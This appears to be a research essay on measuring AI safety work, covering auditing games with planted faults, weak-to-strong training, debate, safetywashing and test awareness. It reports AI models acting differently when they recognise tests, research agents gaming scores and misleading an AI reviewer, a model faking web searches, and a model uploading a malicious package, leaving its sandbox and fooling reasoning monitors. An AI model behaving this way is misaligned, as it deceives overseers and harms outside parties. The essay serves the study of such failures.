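The invented team's score has the same weakness, because it only measures whether the planted fault is on the tool's list. For the tool to help, an auditor also has to open the list, pick out the right concept, turn it into a hypothesis and confirm it by questioning the model. The team had treated these steps as part of L1 too, but had not measured them.

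Suppose an agent wins 35 of 100 games using chat alone, and the list includes the fault in 90% of games. The list then includes the fault in about 58 of the 65 games the agent would otherwise lose. If the agent opens the list in 60% of those 58 games, and reaches the right answer in a quarter of the games where it does, it gains about nine wins. It also opens the list in 21 of the 35 games it would have won anyway, and if false leads make it lose one in seven of those, it loses three wins. The net gain from a tool that scores 90% is therefore about six wins.

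On these invented figures, a list that always named the fault would add about one win. Getting the agent to open the list every time would raise the gain from six wins to about ten, and making the right concept easy enough to recognise in half of games, instead of a quarter, would raise it to about 15. The team should therefore improve how it presents the results before doing more work on the SAE.

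More capable agents and experienced people may need less help of this kind. Before giving up on a tool that fails with one agent, the team could try it with a stronger model and a few human auditors. But a developer will use whatever auditors it has, so the team still needs to know whether the tool helps those auditors.

### Whether the test models deserve this much weight

Ngo objected to shared metrics in general, but two other researchers who replied to Marks had narrower concerns. Fabien Roger argued that building good model organisms is the hardest and most valuable part of the work. He expects most methods to succeed almost always or almost never on a given model, so he would look for a tool that obviously helps a great deal. He cares much less about whether a tool raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. He thinks researchers could already tell roughly which methods worked in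 the first auditing game without running a full audit.

Marks agreed that test models are hard to build. But he replied that agents make the games repeatable, so one researcher can run them several times during a project to see whether it is going well. He also takes intermediate success rates more seriously than Roger does.

Some of the later AuditBench results fit Roger's expectation. For example, one fault was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Agents with chat alone rarely found it, while those with user sampling and a helper found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Sixteen runs are plenty to detect a change that large, but reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 60% on one model would take nearly 400 runs with the tool and as many without it.

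The tool-to-agent gap counts against the other part of Roger's argument. Sheshadri and colleagues would have overrated several tools if they had only tested whether each one revealed evidence. A sensible compromise is to run full audits but report the result for each fault separately. An average gain of ten points could mean a small improvement on every fault or complete success on one fault in ten, and an auditor would use the tool differently in each case.

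Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models may not resemble the systems he finds most dangerous. Current AI systems are bad at hiding secret aims, so investigators can often expose those aims just by prompting cleverly, which he doesn't expect to work on the more dangerous systems. Tools could also help AI agents without helping people much, because people could get the same result with more effort.

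AuditBench strengthens this objection. Its three best tools are all prompting methods, and their advantage shrank or disappeared on the models that were hardest to audit. But the tools that use a model's internals did no better on those models, so the results don't show that interpretability becomes the better method when prompting fails. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training of this kind leaves clear traces inside a model, which may make the planted faults easier to find than natural ones.

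Better test models take a lot of work to build. Marks confirmed that they had been "a huge pain" and estimated that the first one took 8 to 12 person-months. About 30% of that probably went into developing the method of training on invented documents, and he guessed that another model of similar quality would take 1.5 to 3 person-months. At that rate, 56 separate models would take between 7 and 14 person-years. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this work by automating it, but their main results all come from one base model and a few training methods, so their models are much less varied than 56 independently built ones would be.

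### Using faults found after release

Marks fears that if all the evidence comes from model organisms, researchers will develop methods that work only on model organisms. He suggests also testing auditing agents on released models and checking their findings against the faults people discovered when using those models. He mentions GPT-4o, which was prone to flattery, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was prone to reward hacking. In programming, reward hacking can mean writing code that passes the tests without doing what the user wanted. Finding these faults without being told about them would be close to a real audit.

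Such a test would give the invented team direct evidence on L2, whether the tool works on natural faults. But it is harder to score than an ordinary auditing game because nobody has a complete list of a released model's faults. If the agent reports something that isn't on the list of known faults, someone has to check whether it is wrong or has found a new fault. The list will also omit most rare or concealed faults, because deployment seldom reveals them.

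Famous cases create another problem, since the agent may have read about them during training. The safest test would use faults that became public only after the agent's training data ended. Otherwise, researchers should at least ask the agent before the audit what it already knows about the model.

In the closest example from 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had a newer one write the next answer. They then ran an automated audit of those answers to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. When they applied this method to GPT-5.1 after its release, they concluded that the audit would have revealed "calculator hacking" before release. GPT-5.1 had been using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information.

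This is encouraging, but it involves only one fairly common fault, the only significant new one that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT conversations across those releases. An audit can also recognise a kind of fault without accurately predicting how common it will be. For GPT-5.4, a later model, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000, but the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues also didn't compare an auditor's success with and without a particular tool, so they haven't run the test that Marks proposed.

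In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) had an auditing agent reproduce the kinds of behaviour behind a real incident in July 2026. However, they told the agent what to look for, and the incident did not involve a released model. According to Marks, forming the hypothesis is most of the work in an audit, so reproducing a known behaviour is much easier than discovering an unknown one.

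The invented team also has a practical obstacle, because its tool needs a model's activations and outsiders can't get those for GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 3.7. For its pilot on natural faults, it will have to either use openly available models whose users have reported problems or persuade a developer to run the tool on an old model. The second option takes longer to arrange, but the team would also see how a developer's auditors use the list.

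## Measures for research on supervising work that people cannot check

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to judge. Researchers can score an auditing game because the people who built the model know its fault, but they have no known answer to check against in the cases scalable oversight is meant for. Developers train today's chatbots partly on human ratings, which helps only if the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. If people cannot tell whether the code is safe to run, they also cannot tell whether a method for supervising that model has worked.

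Researchers usually solve this by choosing questions with known answers and a supervisor who doesn't know them. They withhold the answers during the experiment, then use them to score the result.

| Design | Supervisor | System under supervision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | People with no expertise in the subject | A model that knows more about it than they do | How good experts judge the result to be |
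| Weak-to-strong training | A small model | A larger model that learns from the small model's answers | The larger model's accuracy on the true answers |
| Debate | A person or a weaker model, acting as judge | Two models that argue for opposing answers | How often the judge picks the right answer |

In sandwiching, the model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. For example, people without medical training might use a chatbot to answer patients' questions, and doctors would grade the answers. If the answers are nearly as good as the doctors' own, the non-experts have drawn on knowledge they couldn't check. Burns and colleagues credit the idea to Cotra (2021) and Bowman (2022). Sandwiching needs two groups of people for every experiment, which is one reason to replace the non-experts with a small model.

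### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Burns and colleagues first trained a small model on true answers, then had it label new examples. They trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the true answers, which gives a ceiling for what it could do. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (strong model trained by weak supervisor − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on true answers − weak supervisor)

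If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the strong model's is 72% when trained on the supervisor's labels, and the strong model's is 80% when trained on the true answers, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on the true answers.

A model trained to copy a weaker one can surpass it. Burns and colleagues suggest that this is because the larger model already represents many tasks well internally, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. On 22 language tasks, their largest models often recovered more than half of the performance gap between the weaker model and a large model trained on correct labels. They usually recovered only about 10% when they had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. This is discouraging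 because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

A simple change helped on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues replaced the weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × strong model's own answer

Suppose α is 0.75, the supervisor assigns a statement a 0.3 probability of being true, and the strong model classifies it as true, which counts as 1. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the strong model towards its own prediction. With the weakest supervisor and the largest model, this method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

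In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that methods AI agents devised reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 on predicting people's preferences between chatbot replies. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding.

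But when the team adapted one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, accuracy improved by only half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. Until someone repeats the test with a better way of reading them, the 0.97 applies to one pair of small models, chosen partly because the gap between them was large.

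### How the ratio can mislead

Researchers need a large gap because a small one makes the PGR unstable. On a test of 1,000 questions, a measured accuracy of 72% has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points. With a 20-point gap, that changes the PGR by up to 0.14 in either direction. With a 2-point gap, it changes the PGR by up to 1.4, which is more than the whole 0-to-1 scale. Errors in the other two accuracies add to this.

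Such small gaps occurred in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), which had one model supervise another of similar size. On a set of school maths problems, the supervisor scored 0.116 and the ceiling was 0.126. On a test of common sense, the supervisor scored 0.894 and the ceiling was 0.891, so the gap was negative. A strong model that scored 0.900, higher than both, would have had a PGR of −2. The paper treats the ratio as invalid in such cases.

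The choice of test questions can change the performance gap recovered (PGR) even when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is wider. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a supervisor score of 11.4% and a ceiling of 19.6% on 500 maths problems, and 9.34% and 20.12% on 5,000. A strong model that scored 15.5% on both sets would have a PGR of 0.50 on the smaller set and 0.57 on the larger.

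A good PGR doesn't show that the weak supervision was worth having. In chess, Burns and colleagues found that some large models trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models with no extra training. For a related problem, *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes a second ratio, which divides the error of a strong model trained only on the few available true answers by the error of the weakly supervised model. If the true answers alone would have produced 75% accuracy in the example above, this ratio is 25/28, or about 0.89. A value below 1 means that the developer would have done better to train on the true answers alone, despite the PGR of 0.6.

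The PGR also doesn't show which errors remain. For example, two strong models trained by a supervisor that answered 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly might each answer 72 correctly but get different questions wrong.

| | Strong model A | Strong model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 60 questions the supervisor got right | 8 | 0 |
| Errors on the 40 questions the supervisor got wrong | 20 | 28 |
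| Answers that agree with the supervisor's | 72 | 88 |
| PGR | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A supervisor reviewing model B's answers would not object to any of the 28 errors, because it had made the same ones. Burns and colleagues found that their strong models' agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the models had copied some of its mistakes. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) describes a more worrying problem called weak-to-strong deception, in which a strong model behaves well on matters its supervisor understands and badly on matters the supervisor doesn't. Researchers can look for this pattern by reporting errors separately for the two kinds of question.

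Correcting the labels before training may not solve this. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that labels improved by the strong model generally keep some of the original bias. The remaining errors would then cluster around particular misunderstandings, which could be the ones that matter for safety.

The withheld answers can also influence the result before the final test. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues could raise the PGR by about 0.10 by using the true answers instead of the weak labels to decide when to stop training. They called this cheating because the supervisor of a future system couldn't do it. They also checked their methods against the true answers many times during development. To limit the effect, they kept their largest model and about half the language tasks out of these checks.

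### Scoring a debate by the judge's accuracy

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested debate with 507 people across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. About half of them started with a mistaken general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

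Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer and the judge could question it. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several judges' choices after the debate, with more weight on confident ones, gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The improvement for single judges is statistically significant, but their final accuracy may be no better than the 50% expected from guessing, because with roughly a hundred judges the margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group, and the nine-point difference between their final scores could be luck. The experiment is fair evidence that debate corrects mistaken people, but weak evidence that a single judge can be trusted after a debate.

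How well debate appears to work also depends on what it is compared with. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), earlier experiments found judges more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But Carro and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered without help, unless the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. A research team should therefore also report the judge's accuracy without help.

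Developers would ultimately use debate to train models, and a judge who does well in a test may do worse once the debaters have learned to win. Carro and colleagues describe two training studies from 2026. In one, Kenton and colleagues found that debate reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method that uses an AI model's ratings. In the other, Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in maths, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Researchers who measure judge accuracy only before training could miss that problem.

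### Whether a weak model makes the same mistakes as a person

All these designs assume that today's weakened supervisor resembles a person supervising a far more capable system. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, which is much like the comparability assumption behind a surrogate index.

Carro and colleagues repeated their debates with AI models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall was not statistically significant. These models already knew most of the answers, so they were poor stand-ins for uninformed people. The researchers therefore also told the models to hold a general belief that was false half the time, which lowered their accuracy before debate to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by ten points and GPT-4o's by seven, but made almost no difference to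 Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.2. A team using a single model as judge could therefore have concluded either that debate works or that it doesn't, depending on the model.

The choice of judge can also reverse the ranking of two methods. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The cooperative procedure did 6.3% better than debate on average with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger judges. Nobody knows how strong people will be as judges relative to future systems, so such rankings need to be checked with human judges.

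The results of weak-to-strong training depend on the kind of mistakes the weak supervisor makes, as well as their number. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case in which each question included the weak supervisor's answer, followed by "What do you think?", so the strong model could copy the supervisor perfectly. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the mixed target. In another experiment, they replaced a weak model's mistakes with the same number of random ones, and the strong model became far more accurate than its labels.

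Future models will have read enormous amounts of human writing and will probably be good at predicting what a person would say, including mistakes. But the large models that Burns and colleagues used were bad at copying small models' mistakes, which may have made their main results too optimistic. They suggested checking whether this was so by having schoolchildren of about eight or nine supervise the strongest models.

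### Whether the strong model already knows the answers or tries to mislead

A strong model may also do well because its training text included similar questions with human answers. It couldn't have learned superhuman work that way. To test whether this explained their results, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a stronger model that had learned from pictures without labels. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%, the strong model reached 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3 = 0.42. Exposure to the answers is therefore not essential. But sorting photographs into familiar categories is very different from tasks such as judging whether a plan is safe, so the test doesn't show how much exposure inflates scores on language tasks.

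As a different precaution, Wen and colleagues made sure that models couldn't solve the test questions simply by remembering training data. General familiarity with how people rate chatbots could still have helped the models.

The experiments provide the least evidence about a strong model that has its own reasons to mislead its supervisor. In weak-to-strong training, the model has no particular reason to hide what it knows. In debate, one side defends a false statement only because the researchers assign it. Carro and colleagues required debaters to stick to their side's general position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards agreement. A model with its own reasons to deceive might tell subtler lies, or argue honestly until the stakes were high.

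The gap in ability between the supervisor and the system it supervises will probably grow too. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), the gains were larger when the two models were closer in size. Burns and colleagues found the same in chess, but on language tasks the PGR rose with the size of the strong model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 experiments with four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but in all four games supervision succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. A result from a single pair of models can't show such a trend, so a funder should ask for results across several sizes of gap.

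### What researchers still cannot measure

*Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists benchmarks the institute would like people to build. One would contain debate questions on which a dishonest system could use obfuscated arguments, built so that an honest opponent can't efficiently point out the mistake. Carro and colleagues limited each side in their debates to 300 words, which leaves little room for this tactic. Good judge accuracy in those debates is therefore not evidence that debate would still work against it.

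AISI also wants tests in which the judge sees only some of an AI agent's actions. Hiding information is a convenient way to weaken a supervisor who would otherwise know too much, but it is an imperfect substitute for a lack of expertise. If someone quoted the right passage from a hidden document, the judge could understand it, whereas a judge without the expertise might not.

AISI knows of no earlier work on two other items. It wants realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. Scores on most benchmarks rise as models grow, so a better score may have nothing to do with the supervision method. It also wants a benchmark for judging research advice, with evidence that scores on it don't simply follow general progress in AI. Research advice rarely has a single right answer that researchers could withhold, so the designs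 in this section don't easily apply to it. But developers already use AI systems in alignment research, and bad advice there could weaken many other safety measures.

A team could test its auditing tool with a weakened supervisor by giving the tool to a small AI agent and having it audit increasingly capable models, each with a planted fault. Suppose the tool raises the agent's success rate by 20 percentage points when the agent and the audited model are equally capable, but by only 3 when the model is much stronger. The team would then have little reason to expect the tool to help people audit systems more capable than themselves, even if its average score looked good.

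## Checking that a better score means safer models

A model can do better on a safety test even if safety research contributed nothing. It may be more capable than the previous model, it may have detected that it was being tested, or people may have optimised the score until it stopped measuring what it used to.

### Scores that rise with general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, on subjects such as school maths, medicine and common sense. They put these in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weighting of the benchmarks, PC₁, along which the models differ most. A model's capability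 score is its weighted total:

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Llama 3 70B scored 4.58, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, reversing the scores on some benchmarks so that higher always meant safer. The correlation between two rankings is 1 if they match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

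| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider right or wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
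| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy test | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so QuALITY, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench look much like capability benchmarks themselves. A benchmark's subject is a poor guide to whether its scores rise with capability. More capable models knew more about ethics but behaved worse in the text games. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either, since random numbers would also correlate weakly.

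The choice of formula can affect whether a better calibration score reflects better calibration or just greater accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their penalties on yes-or-no questions are 0.09 and 0.24, because the Brier score also rewards knowing the answer. On one set of questions, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

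Newer models fit only some of these patterns. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and markedly less sycophantic, so sycophancy does not have to get worse as capability grows. But Sonnet 5 falls short of Anthropic's more capable recent models on alignment overall, which is what we would expect if capability raises such scores. These comparisons cover too few models, all from one developer, to confirm or overturn the 2024 correlations.

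The same system card shows how capability can hide a weakness. On a test of factual knowledge, Mythos 5 answered 20.9% of questions wrongly and declined to answer 5.7%. Sonnet 5 answered 26.5% wrongly and declined 26.6%. Mythos 5 looks more reliable because it made fewer errors. But of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a false answer to 79%, compared with 50% for Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 knew more and was worse at admitting what it didn't know. (Anthropic warns that problems in Sonnet 5's training run may have affected its results.)

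Users don't care why a model stopped giving false answers. If greater capability makes it more truthful, it is safer in that respect, and a developer deciding whether to release it should use the full score. But a more capable model can also do more damage if misused, which a truthfulness score doesn't measure. A funder has to ask how much safer the model is than it would have been without the research.

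Suppose that among older models, each extra point of capability went with 6 more points on a safety test. A new model has 2 more points of capability than its predecessor and scores 15 points higher on the test. Capability would account for 12 of those points and the research for the other 3. This is a rough estimate, because the developers of the most capable models may also do the most safety research, in which case research produced some of the 12 points too. Safety research probably doesn't fully explain why TruthfulQA scores rise with capability, because the correlation was 0.70 even among base models, which have not yet had chat training.

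Comparing treated and untreated copies of one model is a better check, provided researchers measure capability as well as safety. The copies start out equally capable, so even a benchmark that mostly reflects capability across different models can still be useful.

### Models that recognise the test

The best-known case of this problem is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose misbehaviour rate rose from 0% to roughly 8% when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested. The results in Anthropic's system card are more mixed. The main test had 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Anthropic suppressed 14 directions in the model's activations, one at a time, and repeated the experiment on other tests.

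| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested | Misbehaviour normally | Misbehaviour with suppression | Misbehaviour of the older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The 8–9% is the highest of the 14 results, and most of the others were between 0% and 5%. Ten random directions produced no misbehaviour, which suggests that a disturbance of this size isn't enough on its own to cause it.

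The two comparisons with Sonnet 4 suggest different answers about how much of the improvement was real. On the invented temptations, the most effective suppression brought back most of the older model's misbehaviour, and 100 scenarios are too few to reliably distinguish 8% from 11%. On research sabotage, nearly all of the improvement remained. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that this recognition explained some of its low deception rate.

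Counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss cases where it recognizes a test but doesn't say so. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them when Anthropic suppressed a direction related to testing. Unspoken recognition may have influenced the refusal, though Anthropic also thinks the suppression may have damaged the model's reasoning. Recognizing a test could also simply remind the model of its ethical principles, without any plan to deceive.

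For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic suggested that wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also protect real users. Mowshowitz replied that this should not be very hard to check. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

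The system card for Sonnet 5 describes a more direct check, which is to measure how well the model can tell tests from real use. Anthropic compared audit transcripts with real coding sessions and scored each for the model's awareness of being tested. One score came from the model's activations, and another from asking the model afterwards how likely the transcript was to be a test. Anthropic then calculated how often an audit transcript scored higher than a real one. A result of 50% would mean the score could not tell them apart.

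The activations and the model's own ratings both easily picked out scenarios in which every message and tool result was invented, but they disagreed about more realistic ones. The ratings distinguished scenarios built from real sessions from the sessions themselves, while the activations did not. The activations did better on invented scenarios in a working coding environment, where the ratings failed. Anthropic concludes that building tests from real sessions makes them more realistic, but notes that some high-stakes situations have no real sessions to build from.

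A research team can check its own method by comparing results on scenarios that differ in realism. Suppose a training method cuts misbehaviour by 20 percentage points on fully invented scenarios, 12 points on invented scenarios in a real coding environment, and 5 points on scenarios built from real sessions. If the misbehaviour rate was the same on all three sets before training, the results would suggest that much of the 20-point drop comes from the model detecting that it is being tested. The 5-point drop would be the best estimate of the reduction users will see.

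### Scores that people or agents have optimised

Goodhart's law covers several different problems, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

| What goes wrong | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone selects the luckiest result | The best of 150 equally good methods wins because of noise | Score the winner again on new questions |
| The score leaves the range where it was valid | Training against flattery continues until the model is rude | Measure the harm that too much of the fix would cause |
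| Someone games the score | An agent writes training data that imitates the test | Hide the test and inspect how the gain came about |

Luck can add a lot to the top score, even if nobody does anything dishonest. If 150 methods are equally good and each measurement has a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score will be about 8 points too high on average.

In an experiment with Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic exaggerated the differences between the new model's predictions and Sonnet 4's, roughly as if training had gone further in the same direction. The exaggerated model sometimes responded to a user's factual mistake by offering a "reality check". Anthropic suggests that measures against sycophancy could cause rudeness if taken too far. A sycophancy score would keep improving as this happened, even though it would be outside the range where it is a valid indicator. Sonnet 5 may be a mild case,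 since it became less sycophantic but slightly more discouraging and dismissive.

The project in which AI agents invented training methods is a good test of all three problems, because few human teams optimise a score so hard. Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe it in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten faults and shared their results on a leaderboard. The faults were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, power seeking, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violations, compliance with jailbreaks, and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing.

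On each benchmark, an agent's score was the share of the possible improvement that its method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. For example, a method that closes 0.6, 0.6 and 0 of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by doing very well on two benchmarks and ignoring the third. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

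The comparison with human researchers is less informative than it looks. The 28 researchers averaged two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. But on three of the faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so beating the human ideas there meant little. The more useful result may be that agents starting from a human idea did no better than those choosing their own direction.

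Chen and colleagues tested in several ways whether the fixes generalised. They first compared the leading methods on the held-out benchmark, which they had kept hidden from the agents, and chose the one that did best for further testing. Because they had used the benchmark to choose the method, it was no longer an independent test, so they relied on Petri, the automated auditing program, as the final test. The chosen methods reduced the fault in almost every comparison, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

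Some of these tests are more demanding than others. For prompt injection, the held-out benchmark moved from short texts to an agent using tools, which is a real change. For power seeking, it was a set of unseen games from a benchmark the agents had already optimised for, so success shows only that they hadn't overfitted to particular games.

The optimisation also made models worse at following instructions, by amounts the project's rules allowed. Scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A method failed the check on general abilities only if the decline was statistically clear, which in practice meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Each drop was small enough to pass, but declines in all ten are unlikely to be chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

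Some agents also cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. In ten it had written training data in the format of a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved proposals. (Some attempts fell into more than one group.) Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky rerun. The 2.4% includes only the cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

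In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best method scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but this time Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri could no longer serve as the independent final test. The 65% is therefore weaker evidence than the earlier Petri results.

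### Noticing that a task has stopped tracking its goal

Google DeepMind's procedure, in which researchers choose a proxy task that should track a North Star, tells them to keep looking for ways the two could come apart. It doesn't say who should look, how often, or what result should worry them. This is a serious gap, because the people best placed to notice the problem are also the ones whose results look good as long as nobody does. A team can fill it by agreeing on some alarms before it starts optimising. The invented team with the auditing tool might choose these:

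| Alarm | Who checks, and when | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | A colleague outside the team, every three months | Less than half of the latest gain carries over |
| A second measure of a different kind | The team, for each major version | One measure improves while the other stalls or falls |
| Fresh test models | Another group, twice a year | The tool does much worse on the new models than on the old ones |
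| Faults found in use | The team and an auditor, after each published incident | The tool would have missed the fault |

The choice of "half" is a judgement, and the team could reasonably choose another figure. Comparing the latest gains matters more, because the total can hide a recent failure. Suppose that in the first three months the share of auditing games won with the tool rises from 35% to 60% on the team's own test models, and from 34% to 56% on held-out ones. In the next three months, the share on the team's own models rises to 75%, but the share on held-out models reaches only 57%. Over the whole six months, 23 of 40 points have carried over, which still looks acceptable, but in the last three months only 1 of 15 has. Before acting on this, the team should check that the shortfall is larger than the noise between runs.

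The colleague should tell the team only whether the alarm has gone off. If the team sees detailed held-out results and uses them to choose between versions, it will start optimising for those results too.

A second measure is most useful if the same trick wouldn't improve both. In one variation of their project, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. For both sycophancy and power seeking, the novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. Under Petri, the novel method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, a decline the benchmarks didn't show.

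Two measures that rely on the same information can fail together. In one of the July 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later found that monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed this, because they accepted that reasoning too. Its new live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. For the invented team, a second language model judging the same list of concepts would add little. A better second measure would be to have auditors confirm each suspected fault by questioning the model.

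New test models need faults planted with a different training method, because success rates in AuditBench depended heavily on the method used. If another group plants new faults with the old method, the tool may keep succeeding by detecting traces of that method.

Comparing scores with real faults is the slowest way to find out that a score is misleading, but it can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Before release, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its behaviour and ahead of most earlier Claude models. When Anthropic later recreated parts of the incidents, Mythos 5 was the most likely of the tested models to attack outside targets or leave its sandbox. In one exercise it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The pre-release assessment covered many other kinds of behaviour,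 so its overall conclusion could still have been fair. But it did not reveal misalignment this severe, because Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no permitted solution.

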